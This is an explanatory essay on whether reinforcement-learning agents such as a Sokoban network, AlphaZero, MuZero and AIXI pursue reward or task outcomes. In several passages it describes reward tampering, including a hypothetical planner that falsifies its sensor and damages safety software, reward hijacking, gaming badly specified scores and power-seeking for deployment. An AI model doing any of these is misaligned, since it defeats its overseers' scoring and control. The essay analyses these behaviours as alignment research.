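# Why board-game and puzzle agents cannot reveal whether planners seek reward or task outcomes

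## What is the difference between seeking reward and seeking the task outcome?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a scoring rule turns what happens there into a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high rewards become more common. This method has produced agents that play chess and Go better than any human. Some of these agents plan, meaning they work out where a line of moves would lead before they make the first one. Researchers disagree about whether these agents plan for the reward or for the result in the game that earned it, such as checkmate.

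### One episode of Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives this as a reason to use the game as a test of planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on ten-by-ten levels with four boxes each. At each step, the network receives a picture of the board with one pixel per square, and the player moves up, down, left or right. An episode is one attempt at a level, and lasts at most 120 steps in the tests.

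The agent's policy is its way of choosing moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the policy takes everything the agent has observed so far in the episode and gives each possible move a probability. The program then picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

After each move, the training program computes a number, called the reward signal, from the state of the board and what has just changed on it. The rule that computes this number is the reward function. Taufeeque and colleagues' rule subtracts 0.1 for every step, adds 1 when a box is pushed onto a target, subtracts 1 when a box is pushed off one, and adds 10 for finishing the level. The return is the sum of these numbers over the episode. On a level with four boxes, an agent that finishes in 40 steps without pushing a box off a target gets a return of −4 + 4 + 10 = 10, and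 one that takes 60 steps gets 8. Many training setups discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. The return from step t is then R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …, where γ is no greater than 1.

Besides the policy, the network outputs a value function, which is a learned estimate of the return expected from the current position. If the actual return is higher than this estimate, the training algorithm makes the moves that led to it more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. Guez and colleagues write the policy update as (g − v)∇log π(a), where g is the return (in practice partly estimated), v is the value estimate, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the move the agent made.

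During training, the learning algorithm receives the reward and uses it to change the network's weights. The network receives a picture of the board, which does not include the reward. Once training has ended, a researcher can switch off the reward function and the network will play exactly as before. The network may still seek reward, but we cannot infer that from the training loop.

The Sokoban network is model-free, meaning that nobody built into it a search procedure or a model of how the board responds to moves. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, are explicit planners. Their programs choose each move by searching through sequences of future moves, using the rules of the game in AlphaZero's case and a learned model in MuZero's. The two kinds of agent differ less in behaviour than in code. Guez and colleagues designed the kind of network that Taufeeque's group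 later studied, and theirs solved 99 percent of its test levels after a billion training steps. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. So either kind of agent may use lookahead, meaning computation that represents future moves or states and uses them to choose the present move.

### Four things the agent might pursue

A network that finishes nearly every Sokoban level could be seeking at least four things: the reward signal, whatever the reward function rewards, the task outcome, or some proxy for these. To tell them apart, we have to imagine something going wrong.

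The reward signal is the number the agent receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a chess agent whose judge gives a verdict of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent receives r = d(verdict), where d is whatever happens to the verdict before it reaches the agent. Normally d changes nothing. But an agent able to interfere with d could receive a 1 in a lost position, which is as good as winning if the agent is pursuing the signal.

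An agent that pursues whatever the reward function rewards seeks a high score under that function, whether or not the reward signal reaches it. If a fault in the Sokoban training program changes every reward to zero before it arrives, an agent that seeks the signal has no reason left to finish the level, but this agent carries on because the function still scores a finished level at 10. If the programmer rewrites the function to reward boxes in corners, this agent starts pushing boxes into corners once it has learned of the change.

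The task outcome is a state of the board in which every box is on a target. The rewritten rule rewards boxes in corners, but it doesn't change the task outcome, so an agent that pursues that outcome will still push boxes onto targets.

A proxy is a feature that accompanied reward in training but is neither the reward signal nor the task outcome. In the pictures that Taufeeque's group fed to their network, only the targets are pink, so a network could in principle have learned to bring boxes to pink squares. In a level with blue targets and a useless pink alcove, such a network would push boxes into the alcove, which would neither solve the level nor earn reward.

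These cases are easy to confuse with the exploitation of a badly specified reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes such exploitation from wireheading, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed. Its example of exploitation is a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The reward was computed as specified, but the specification rewarded the appearance of a grasp when the designers wanted a real one. A gripper that behaves like this may be pursuing that appearance or pursuing reward, and we can't tell which from the behavior. Reports of agents gaming a badly written score are therefore weaker evidence of reward-seeking than they seem.

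### Turner's definition

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably makes choices like "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". Collecting a lot of reward is not enough. In his example, the agent can either receive the reward without eating any pizza, or eat the pizza and receive no reward.

The definition concerns only an agent's choices. Turner says explicitly that an agent can meet it without representing reward or searching for it. An agent can also represent reward without meeting the definition. The Sokoban network represents something about reward, since one of its outputs estimates future return. But in the setup of Guez and colleagues, the moves come from the policy, and the estimate serves as a baseline during training. Finding the estimate therefore doesn't show whether the network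 would choose the reward or the boxes on their targets if it couldn't have both.

An agent is reward-seeking if it chooses reward without the task outcome over the task outcome without reward, and outcome-seeking if it chooses the reverse. The distinction depends on situations where an agent can get one without the other. These two categories are coarser than the four objectives above. An agent that pursues the reward function's verdict will look outcome-seeking when the delivery line is broken, because it keeps finishing levels that bring it no reward. It will look reward-seeking when the programmer rewrites the rule, because it abandons the targets for the corners. The agent that follows pink squares will look like either, depending on where the pink is. A single test can sort agents into two groups, but it may take more than one to identify what an agent is pursuing.

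The difference matters because in any real system the reward function is itself part of the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats it as an implemented object, typically code, that converts information about the state into a number. An agent that seeks to maximize that number may have an incentive to tamper with the code or its output. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a hypothetical planning agent whose reward function reads a paperclip count that a sensor sends to an input register in the agent's computer. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, but also by altering the sensor to report too many or by writing a large number directly into the register. Because the register can hold a number far larger than any factory's output, Holtman notes that tampering looks attractive even with a 1 percent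 chance of success. Such an agent would also be mostly indifferent to any damage it did to the rest of the computer in the process, including damage to safety software.

Holtman's planner seeks the number because he defined it that way. Whether training produces such agents is in dispute. An agent that sought paperclips would have no direct reason to touch the register, since a false count adds no paperclips. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a design with a similar effect, in which the planner simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. A future in which someone has rewritten that function to give endless reward scores no higher for it, because the planner still uses the current function. An outcome-seeker might still have an indirect reason to interfere with its rewards, such as stopping further training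 from changing what it pursues. But it would do so to protect the outcome, and would have no reason to continue once the threat was gone.

Turner claims that trained agents do not generally optimize reward, because reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and that computation may well have been about boxes or pizza rather than reward. He was writing mainly about model-free agents, and whether the claim also holds for agents that plan is disputed.

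### The reward hypothesis

Textbooks usually describe maximizing total reward as the agent's sole objective. This description rests on the reward hypothesis, a principle due to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of "a received scalar signal", a single number that arrives at each step. If that is right, it can seem odd to ask whether an agent trained on reward pursues reward.

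Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true for the hypothesis to hold. They take a goal to be a preference ordering over possible histories, or over lotteries between histories. They then prove that a reward function depending only on the latest step can express the ordering exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

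- Completeness: the ordering ranks any two prospects, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: it contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
- Continuity: for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

The paper adds the fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same step before two different futures must shrink the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ, or leave it unchanged. When all five axioms hold, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest, which is the standard discounted return.

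Some goals fail these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of someone who regards happiness and justice as incomparable. That person's preferences have no complete ordering, so no reward function can express them. By contrast, a bonus for finishing and a small penalty for each step adequately express the goal of finishing a Sokoban level quickly.

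But even where the hypothesis holds, it is only a claim that some reward function can express a goal somebody already has. Bowling and colleagues separate the case in which the agent itself holds the preferences from the case in which a designer holds them and sends a learning signal to a separate agent. Training a network on Sokoban is an example of the second case. The theorem shows that the signal can express the designer's goal. It doesn't cover learning algorithms or neural networks, so the designer can't use it to predict which of the four candidates the network will have learned from the signal by the end of training.

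We also cannot infer that the finished network seeks reward from the fact that it acts as if it were maximizing one. Holtman shows that any policy maximizes some reward function, such as one that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Even a Sokoban player that walks into the same wall for 120 steps maximizes a reward function of this kind, though nobody would conclude that it was trying to obtain the reward.

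## Why do reward and outcome coincide in chess, Go and Sokoban?

In chess, the training program pays the agent for winning, and no legal move brings the payment without the win or the win without the payment. Sokoban is the same, since the bonus for finishing a level arrives exactly when the last box reaches a target. A researcher could watch a million games without once seeing the agent choose between reward and outcome. The argument for this is short:

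1. A fixed rule computes the reward from what happens in the game.
2. Every action open to the agent is a move in the game.
3. So the agent cannot reach a state that has the reward without the outcome, or the outcome without the reward.

A closed game is an environment where the agent cannot change how the training program computes or delivers the reward.

The fixed rule is simplest in chess and Go. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes the reward in both games as a reward for winning. *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a chess agent receives nothing until a long sequence of moves has ended in a win or a loss. Sokoban's rule also gives rewards during play, and because it penalizes each step, the outcome has to include the number of steps taken. But in all three games, anyone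 with a record of the moves could work out every reward.

Reward and outcome coincide in chess partly because a chess program can only choose among legal moves, and no sequence of legal moves alters the code that scores them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that even a board game's score "must be computed somewhere", so an agent able to act broadly enough could tamper with it, like Holtman's paperclip planner. A chess-playing robot with an arm could press the scorekeeper's button, so the argument would not apply to it. The argument can also fail for software. Some agents win video games by exploiting glitches, and if a strange series of legal moves made a chess program record a loss as a win, the agent could get the reward without winning.

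An outside fault, such as a power cut just after checkmate, can separate reward from outcome. But the agent still cannot choose between them, because none of its moves would cause the fault.

### Expected reward and expected outcome

We can state the argument more exactly in the notation of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Let o be an outcome, either a final result or a whole episode, and let ρ(o | π) be the probability that policy π produces it. The reward r(o) depends only on the outcome. An agent that seeks reward picks the policy with the highest expected reward, Σ ρ(o | π) r(o), summed over all outcomes. An agent that seeks the outcome has its own measure u(o) of how good each outcome is, and picks the policy with the highest Σ ρ(o | π) u(o).

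Now suppose that r(o) = a·u(o) + b, where a is positive. Since probabilities add up to 1, it follows for every policy that

Σ ρ(o | π) r(o) = a · Σ ρ(o | π) u(o) + b.

Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two quantities is larger. The two agents therefore rank all policies in the same order and will choose the same moves.

The same holds inside a search. A typical chess program assigns a value to the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, taking the highest value where it is the agent's turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's. Multiplying every value by a positive number a and adding b doesn't change their order, so the program chooses the same move. Suppose a researcher finds that a network computes a rook sacrifice, the forced reply and the mate that follows before it plays the sacrifice. An agent seeking reward and an agent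 seeking the mate would both have examined that line.

Even mistakes fit both readings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard model of an imperfect player, the Boltzmann-rational policy, which gives each move a probability proportional to exp(β × value). Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If reward equals a × outcome + b, with a positive, a reward-seeker with setting β plays exactly like an outcome-seeker with setting aβ, because b cancels and a multiplies β. So a researcher who doesn't know β in advance can't use mistakes to tell the two agents apart.

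This matters for how we update our beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after some evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is on the one hypothesis divided by how probable it is on the other:

P(reward-seeking | play) / P(outcome-seeking | play) = [P(play | reward-seeking) / P(play | outcome-seeking)] × [P(reward-seeking) / P(outcome-seeking)].

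A reward-seeking agent and an outcome-seeking agent would make the same moves with the same probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If someone initially thinks outcome-seeking is three times as likely as reward-seeking, the odds stay at three to one however many times the agent wins.

The likelihood ratio is 1 for two agents that differ only in whether they seek reward or the task outcome. Someone who believed that reward-seekers generally become stronger players could treat strong play as evidence of reward-seeking. But they would need a basis for that belief other than game records, because no one can tell from those records which strong players seek reward.

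The argument also assumes that the agent itself expects reward and outcome to coincide. An agent that wrongly expected a reward for stalemate would aim for stalemate if it sought reward, and for checkmate if it sought a win. But the agent would not receive that reward, and further training would weaken both the expectation and the habit of playing for stalemate.

### What a draw is worth

Games do reveal something about what an agent seeks. Suppose a chess agent can choose between two moves. Move A wins half the time and draws half the time, while move B wins 70 percent of the time and loses 30 percent. If the reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for B.

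An agent that doesn't care about reward but counts a draw as half a win also prefers A. An agent that cares only about wins prefers B. But if the designer had set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, a reward-seeking agent would also prefer B.

| What the agent values | Win | Draw | Loss | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of +1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
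| Results, a draw being half a win | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A |
| Wins only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Reward of 1 for a win, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |

The top two rows fit the formula with a = 2 and b = −1, since 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4. If a loss is worth 0, a win 1 and a draw d, then A is worth 0.5 + 0.5d and B is worth 0.7, so the agent prefers A whenever d is above 0.4. Its choice therefore gives us a bound on how much it values a draw. With enough such choices, we could work out that value quite precisely, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent valued the draw itself or the reward attached to it.

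Go offers a similar test. Suppose an agent must choose between a move that wins by half a point 99 percent of the time and one that wins by twenty points 95 percent of the time. If it picks the first, it puts winning ahead of the margin, but it could be seeking either the win itself or a reward that the designer attached to winning. Under its usual rules, Go has no draws, so a game has only two possible results. Any two measures that rank a win above a loss are therefore related by r = a·u + b, and the condition in the formula holds automatically.

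If an agent trained on +1, 0 and −1 kept choosing B, it would not be maximizing expected reward, but its choice would not show that it sought the outcome. Every win would still bring +1, so the agent would never have given up reward for a win or a win for reward. An agent that wanted to receive +1 as often as possible and was indifferent between 0 and −1 would also choose B. In chess with these rewards, each result has its own number, so we can translate any preference among results into a preference among numbers, and the other way round.

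Reward no longer identifies the result if two results earn the same reward. If a win earns 1 and any other result earns 0, an agent that played for draws in lost positions would be pursuing something besides reward, because a draw earns no more than a loss. It would not be pursuing the task outcome either, because the rule doesn't reward draws.

### How this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

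Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out from an agent's behavior which reward function it is maximizing. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* identifies the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many different reward functions make the same behavior optimal. An extreme case, mentioned in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, including one that loses every game.

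In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a more useful family of cases. A potential is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. If every move from state s to state s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward, where γ is the discount factor, the optimal policy stays the same. To see why, suppose that γ is 1 and that Φ in chess is 0.1 for each pawn the agent is ahead, and zero once the game is over. Winning a pawn then adds 0.1 to the reward immediately. If the agent goes on to win the game a pawn up, the reward for the last move is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the potential falls back to zero. The total is 1, as it would have been without the bonus. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

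So optimal play can't show whether a chess agent's reward includes this bonus for pawns. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to find which function of the state an agent maximizes, and the rewards with and without the bonus are both functions of the board state. Even if they found that the agent maximizes a function worth 1 for checkmate and nothing for pawns, they still wouldn't know whether it seeks checkmate or the number 1 that the training program delivers for it.

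*Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* suggests viewing the reward signal as a special dimension of the state, so that each state consists of a board and the reward delivered. One candidate function equals 1 when the board shows a win and 0 otherwise. Another equals the reward delivered. In a game with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the two functions agree in every state that can occur. They differ only in impossible states, such as a lost board with a reward of 1.

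Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer learns nothing about the rewards of transitions a Boltzmann-rational agent cannot reach, even with unlimited records of the agent's behavior and exact knowledge of how often it makes each mistake. They call a state reachable if some possible sequence of moves leads to it from a starting state. In a closed game, any transition where the reward delivered would differ from the outcome on the board is unreachable.

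Watching an agent in more environments can reduce some kinds of ambiguity about its reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates representational ambiguity, which the paper argues is superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which an observer can remove by choosing new environments. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives examples of representational ambiguity: adding a constant to the reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is optimal.

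For a chess agent, new environments might have unusual starting positions, or knights that move differently. Testing in these environments could expose an agent that values pawns for their own sake, because it would sometimes pass up a win to keep its pawns. But however many variants we tried, they wouldn't expose an agent that seeks the reward number delivered to it, as long as each variant was also a closed game.

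### Selection for reward

An agent's play doesn't make it more or less likely that the agent seeks reward rather than the task outcome, so we might look at its training instead. Training makes rewarded behavior more common, so it may seem to select for agents that seek reward, which would mean that a strong chess player probably seeks reward.

Turner thinks this argument proves too much. In his example, an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In general, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever is necessary and sufficient for reward. The chess agent gets +1 if and only if it wins, so training can't use results to favor agents that seek the +1 over agents that seek the win. Turner also points to evolution, which selected animals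 for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

Turner is right that selection alone gives no reason to expect reward-seekers, but the same is true of outcome-seekers, since an agent that went for red objects would do just as well. Although selection favors neither, one may still be more likely than the other, because a learning algorithm changes a network's weights in small steps, and these may lead more easily to one kind of agent. Which kind is easier to reach depends on the network and the algorithm, and can't be determined from the finished agent's games.

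*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* extends the point to AI systems more broadly. One system might aim at reward for its own sake, another might seek long-term power and earn reward because that gets it deployed, and a third might have a mix of habits and smaller aims that fit the training tasks. In training, all three would do whatever is rewarded most, including exploiting flaws in the scoring where they could.

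The agent is no better able than its observers to separate reward from outcome. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world pleases its designers, and has to work out what that was. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and Cohen et al. write that "no observation can refute that." A chess agent that formed hypotheses about its reward would face the same difficulty, because wins and rewards had always occurred together in its experience. A trained chess network may not form such hypotheses, and Turner's argument doesn't assume that it does.

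### Is the distinction empty?

The difference between seeking reward and seeking the outcome lies in what the agent would do in other settings, so it can be real even if no game could ever show it. Similarly, two accountants who have never had access to the firm's money may have identical records without being equally honest, because one of them would steal if she could.

This kind of difference can matter a great deal for AI systems that act outside their training. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of systems that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Two such systems may behave identically in training but very differently afterwards if one seeks reward and the other exploits flaws only out of habits that suited its training tasks. The first has a reason to find new ways of getting reward as it becomes more capable, while the second is unlikely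 to pursue strategies that go far beyond its habits.

The objection is stronger against a network that can only play chess. Its only outputs are chess moves, and its input cannot include a picture of the scorekeeper's button. To ask what it would do elsewhere, we have to imagine a changed game that it could still play, with the same pieces and moves but a different link between results and reward. Its choices there might follow no pattern. In that case, it would seek neither reward nor the outcome in any sense that went beyond the original game.

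### Does simplicity favor one reading?

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, we often prefer the simpler one. This is partly why Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis. Reward is a simple goal, and an agent that wants it for its own sake doesn't need to reason that reward would help it get something else.

In chess, however, one could argue the opposite. A network that sees only the board could represent checkmate from the board alone, but to seek reward it would also need to represent reward and its connection to checkmate. I see no way to settle from games which consideration should count for more. Both belong to the prior odds in Bayes' rule, so if simplicity makes one reading four times as likely as the other before the agent plays, the likelihood ratio of 1 leaves it four times as likely afterwards. Even if the simplicity argument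 for reward-seeking succeeds, it may not single out reward-seeking. According to Redwood Research, the assumptions that make reward-seekers plausible also make "fitness-seekers" plausible, which is its term for agents with related aims.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a further reason for caution about simplicity. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. For example, a chess champion could be a brilliant player who wants to win, or someone who wants to lose and gets every decision exactly backwards.

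Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, describing the champion as wanting to lose is about as complex as describing the champion as wanting to win, so we can't reject the second description as needlessly complicated. We can turn the first description into the second by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner. Some absurd descriptions are simpler than the sensible one, such as an agent that values nothing and has a planner that produces the champion's moves whatever the reward function is. The measure depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages they consider reasonable.

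The theorem concerns people whose mistakes follow no known pattern. Both readings of a chess agent, that it seeks reward or that it seeks to win, assume a competent planner, so the theorem doesn't show that simplicity is useless for choosing between them. But it shows that the simplest description of behavior can be wrong about what someone wants. Anyone who relies on simplicity here would have to argue that training tends to produce the simpler kind of agent, and the evidence would have to come from studying how networks learn.

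## Does explicit search show that AlphaZero and MuZero seek reward?

AlphaZero and MuZero choose their moves by searching, and the search algorithms are published. We can therefore trace where each number in the search comes from and how the program uses it, which we can't do from game records. If the number the search maximizes could only stand for reward, that would settle the dispute for these two systems. In board games, however, it is an estimate of the final result, and the reward is computed from that same result, so the number could stand for either.

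### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as a neural network combined with a search. The network, with weights θ, takes a position s and computes (p, v) = f_θ(s). The output p gives each move a probability, and the number v estimates the final outcome z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

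The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations by running simulations, 800 of them for each move during training. For every move a in a position s, it keeps a visit count N(s, a), an average value Q(s, a) and the network's probability P(s, a). Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

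Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a)) · (c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)),

where ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from s. This formula, the pUCT rule, appears in the MuZero paper by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, with c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The first term favors moves that have done well so far. The second favors moves that the network thinks likely and the search has rarely tried. The last bracket hardly matters at this scale, since it only grows from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits.

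Because the rule adds values to probabilities, it needs values between 0 and 1, so let a loss count as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. Suppose White is considering a capture and a quiet move. Of the first ten simulations, seven went through the capture, with an average value of 0.60, and three through the quiet move, with an average of 0.55. The network gave the capture a probability of 0.6 and the quiet move 0.4. The eleventh simulation then has four steps:

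1. Selection: the capture scores 0.60 + 0.6 × √10/8 × 1.25 ≈ 0.90, and the quiet move scores 0.55 + 0.4 × √10/4 × 1.25 ≈ 0.95. The search follows the quiet move, which has a lower average but fewer visits. It picks Black's reply by the same formula, with values counted from Black's side, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: the search adds this position to the tree, with the network's probabilities for the moves available there.
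3. Evaluation: the network values the new position at 0.95 for White. If the position had been checkmate, AlphaZero would have used the exact score from the rules instead.
4. Backup: the search updates the average of every move on the path. The quiet move now has four visits and an average of (3 × 0.55 + 0.95)/4 = 0.65, which puts it ahead of the capture.

After the last simulation, the program chooses its move by visit count. If 620 simulations went through the quiet move and 180 through the capture, then during training it plays the quiet move with a probability of 77.5 percent. In matches, it always plays the most visited move.

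The table gives each value in this example both as an expected reward, on the original scale from −1 to +1, and as one mix of results that would produce it.

| Quantity | Value in the search | Expected reward | A mix of results with this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New position | 0.95 | 0.9 | 90% wins, 10% draws |
| Quiet move, after backup | 0.65 | 0.3 | 50% wins, 30% draws, 20% losses |
| Capture | 0.60 | 0.2 | 40% wins, 40% draws, 20% losses |
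| Quiet move, before backup | 0.55 | 0.1 | 30% wins, 50% draws, 20% losses |

Someone who thinks AlphaZero seeks reward can take the third column as what the search is about, and someone who thinks it seeks to win can take the fourth.

### What the value network learns

AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned chess from 44 million games against itself. After each game, the training program scores the final position by the rules to get z, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

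l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network's predicted value is far from the final result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities computed from the search's visit counts, so the network learns to give high probability to the moves that the search would visit most. The third penalizes large weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

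The first term determines what v means. Suppose White wins five out of ten games from a certain position, draws three and loses two. The value that minimizes the total squared error is the average of z, which is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The network has learned both the average result of these games and their average reward. The loss doesn't include captures, so a rook affects v only through its effect on results.

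DeepMind's papers describe the same number in AlphaZero as both an outcome and a reward. Silver and colleagues call this number, z, the "game outcome", while Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaZero as designed for games with "undiscounted terminal rewards".

### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to know where a move leads, which moves are legal and when the game is over. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, made up of three functions:

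- The representation function turns the positions observed so far into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k).
- The prediction function computes move probabilities and a value from a hidden state: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

The search then runs over hidden states instead of board positions. These states need not resemble the board, because training only requires them to yield accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards.

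MuZero has an output for predicted reward, so it may look like a clearer case of reward-seeking than AlphaZero. When a simulation ends after l moves, the search passes back to step k the estimate

G^k = r^{k+1} + γr^{k+2} + … + γ^{l−k−1}r^l + γ^{l−k}v^l,

which adds up the predicted rewards along the way and the value at the end, discounted by γ. But for chess, shogi and Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues set the discount to 1 and give no rewards before the end of the game. They also leave the reward prediction out of the loss. The estimate then reduces to v^l, and the training target for v is the final result, as in AlphaZero. In board games, then, training never teaches the reward output anything, and the search depends on the value output alone.

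AlphaZero's search stops when it reaches checkmate and takes the score from the rules. MuZero's search always uses the network's value instead, and can even continue past checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value. So while playing chess, MuZero's search never uses the actual reward. MuZero still matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go.

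The reward output does matter in the 57 Atari games on which DeepMind also tested MuZero. There the discount is 0.997, and the network learns to predict the reward for each action. But that reward is based on the points the action scores, so predicting the reward again amounts to predicting the points.

### AIXI, an agent defined to maximize reward

AIXI, a theoretical planner proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, seeks reward by definition, though no real computer could run it. At each step, it receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has received so far, giving a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across these programs.

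AIXI receives reward as a number from outside, and the programs it considers include different explanations of how that number is produced. It can therefore compare a future in which it completes its task with one in which it tampers with the source of the number and receives more reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* calls AIXI a Bayes-optimal reinforcement learner that eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", and so cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. AlphaZero also looks ahead, but its search cannot represent a future in which reward and task outcome differ, because its tree contains only positions that legal moves can reach, and the rules give each final position a single score.

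An agent that maximizes expected reward may still get little reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses how AIXI depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which acts as the programming language and so determines each program's length. An unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It would still take the action with the highest expected reward, but its expectations would be badly wrong.

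### Are planners an exception to Turner's claim?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner agrees that AIXI explicitly maximizes reward, but he knows of no real system whose training leads towards AIXI. In 2023 he added a note explaining that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as in the Sokoban experiments. He still thinks its main lessons apply more generally, and in later online discussions he argued that AlphaZero is not an exception.

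Turner cares about how much of a system's optimization comes from searching on reward itself. If a planner scores the end of each line by its actual reward, and most of its success comes from that search, he is willing to say that it optimizes reward. In AlphaZero, though, the network evaluates the position at the end of most lines. The network learned from past rewards, but it may track something that correlated with them, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner also pointed out that AlphaZero is still extremely good without its search.

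Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that the network's values come from reward and that the system corrects them towards it. If the network overrates a losing capture, the search looks further ahead, reaches the loss and lowers the capture's average value. With enough simulations, the search would cover the whole game and score every line by its true reward, so errors in the network would no longer matter. Branwen compares the network to a cache, which stores results to save time but doesn't change what a program computes.

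Another participant argued that planners like AlphaZero aim for high learned value. When such an agent simulates a possible future, it usually scores that future with its learned value function and uses the actual reward only when the game is about to end. The learned values might come to match reward with enough training, but this depends on the environment. In the real world, an agent can't try every action and can't undo many of the actions it takes, so its values might never match reward.

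### How much of the work does search do?

Turner's test is difficult to apply because the same trained system can count as a reward-seeker or not, depending on how long it searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long a trained MuZero could search. In Atari, it played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's first choice, and it stopped improving at around 100 simulations. In Go, it kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. If we judge by how much search adds to playing strength, a Go program becomes more of a reward-seeker with more time per move, although its weights stay the same.

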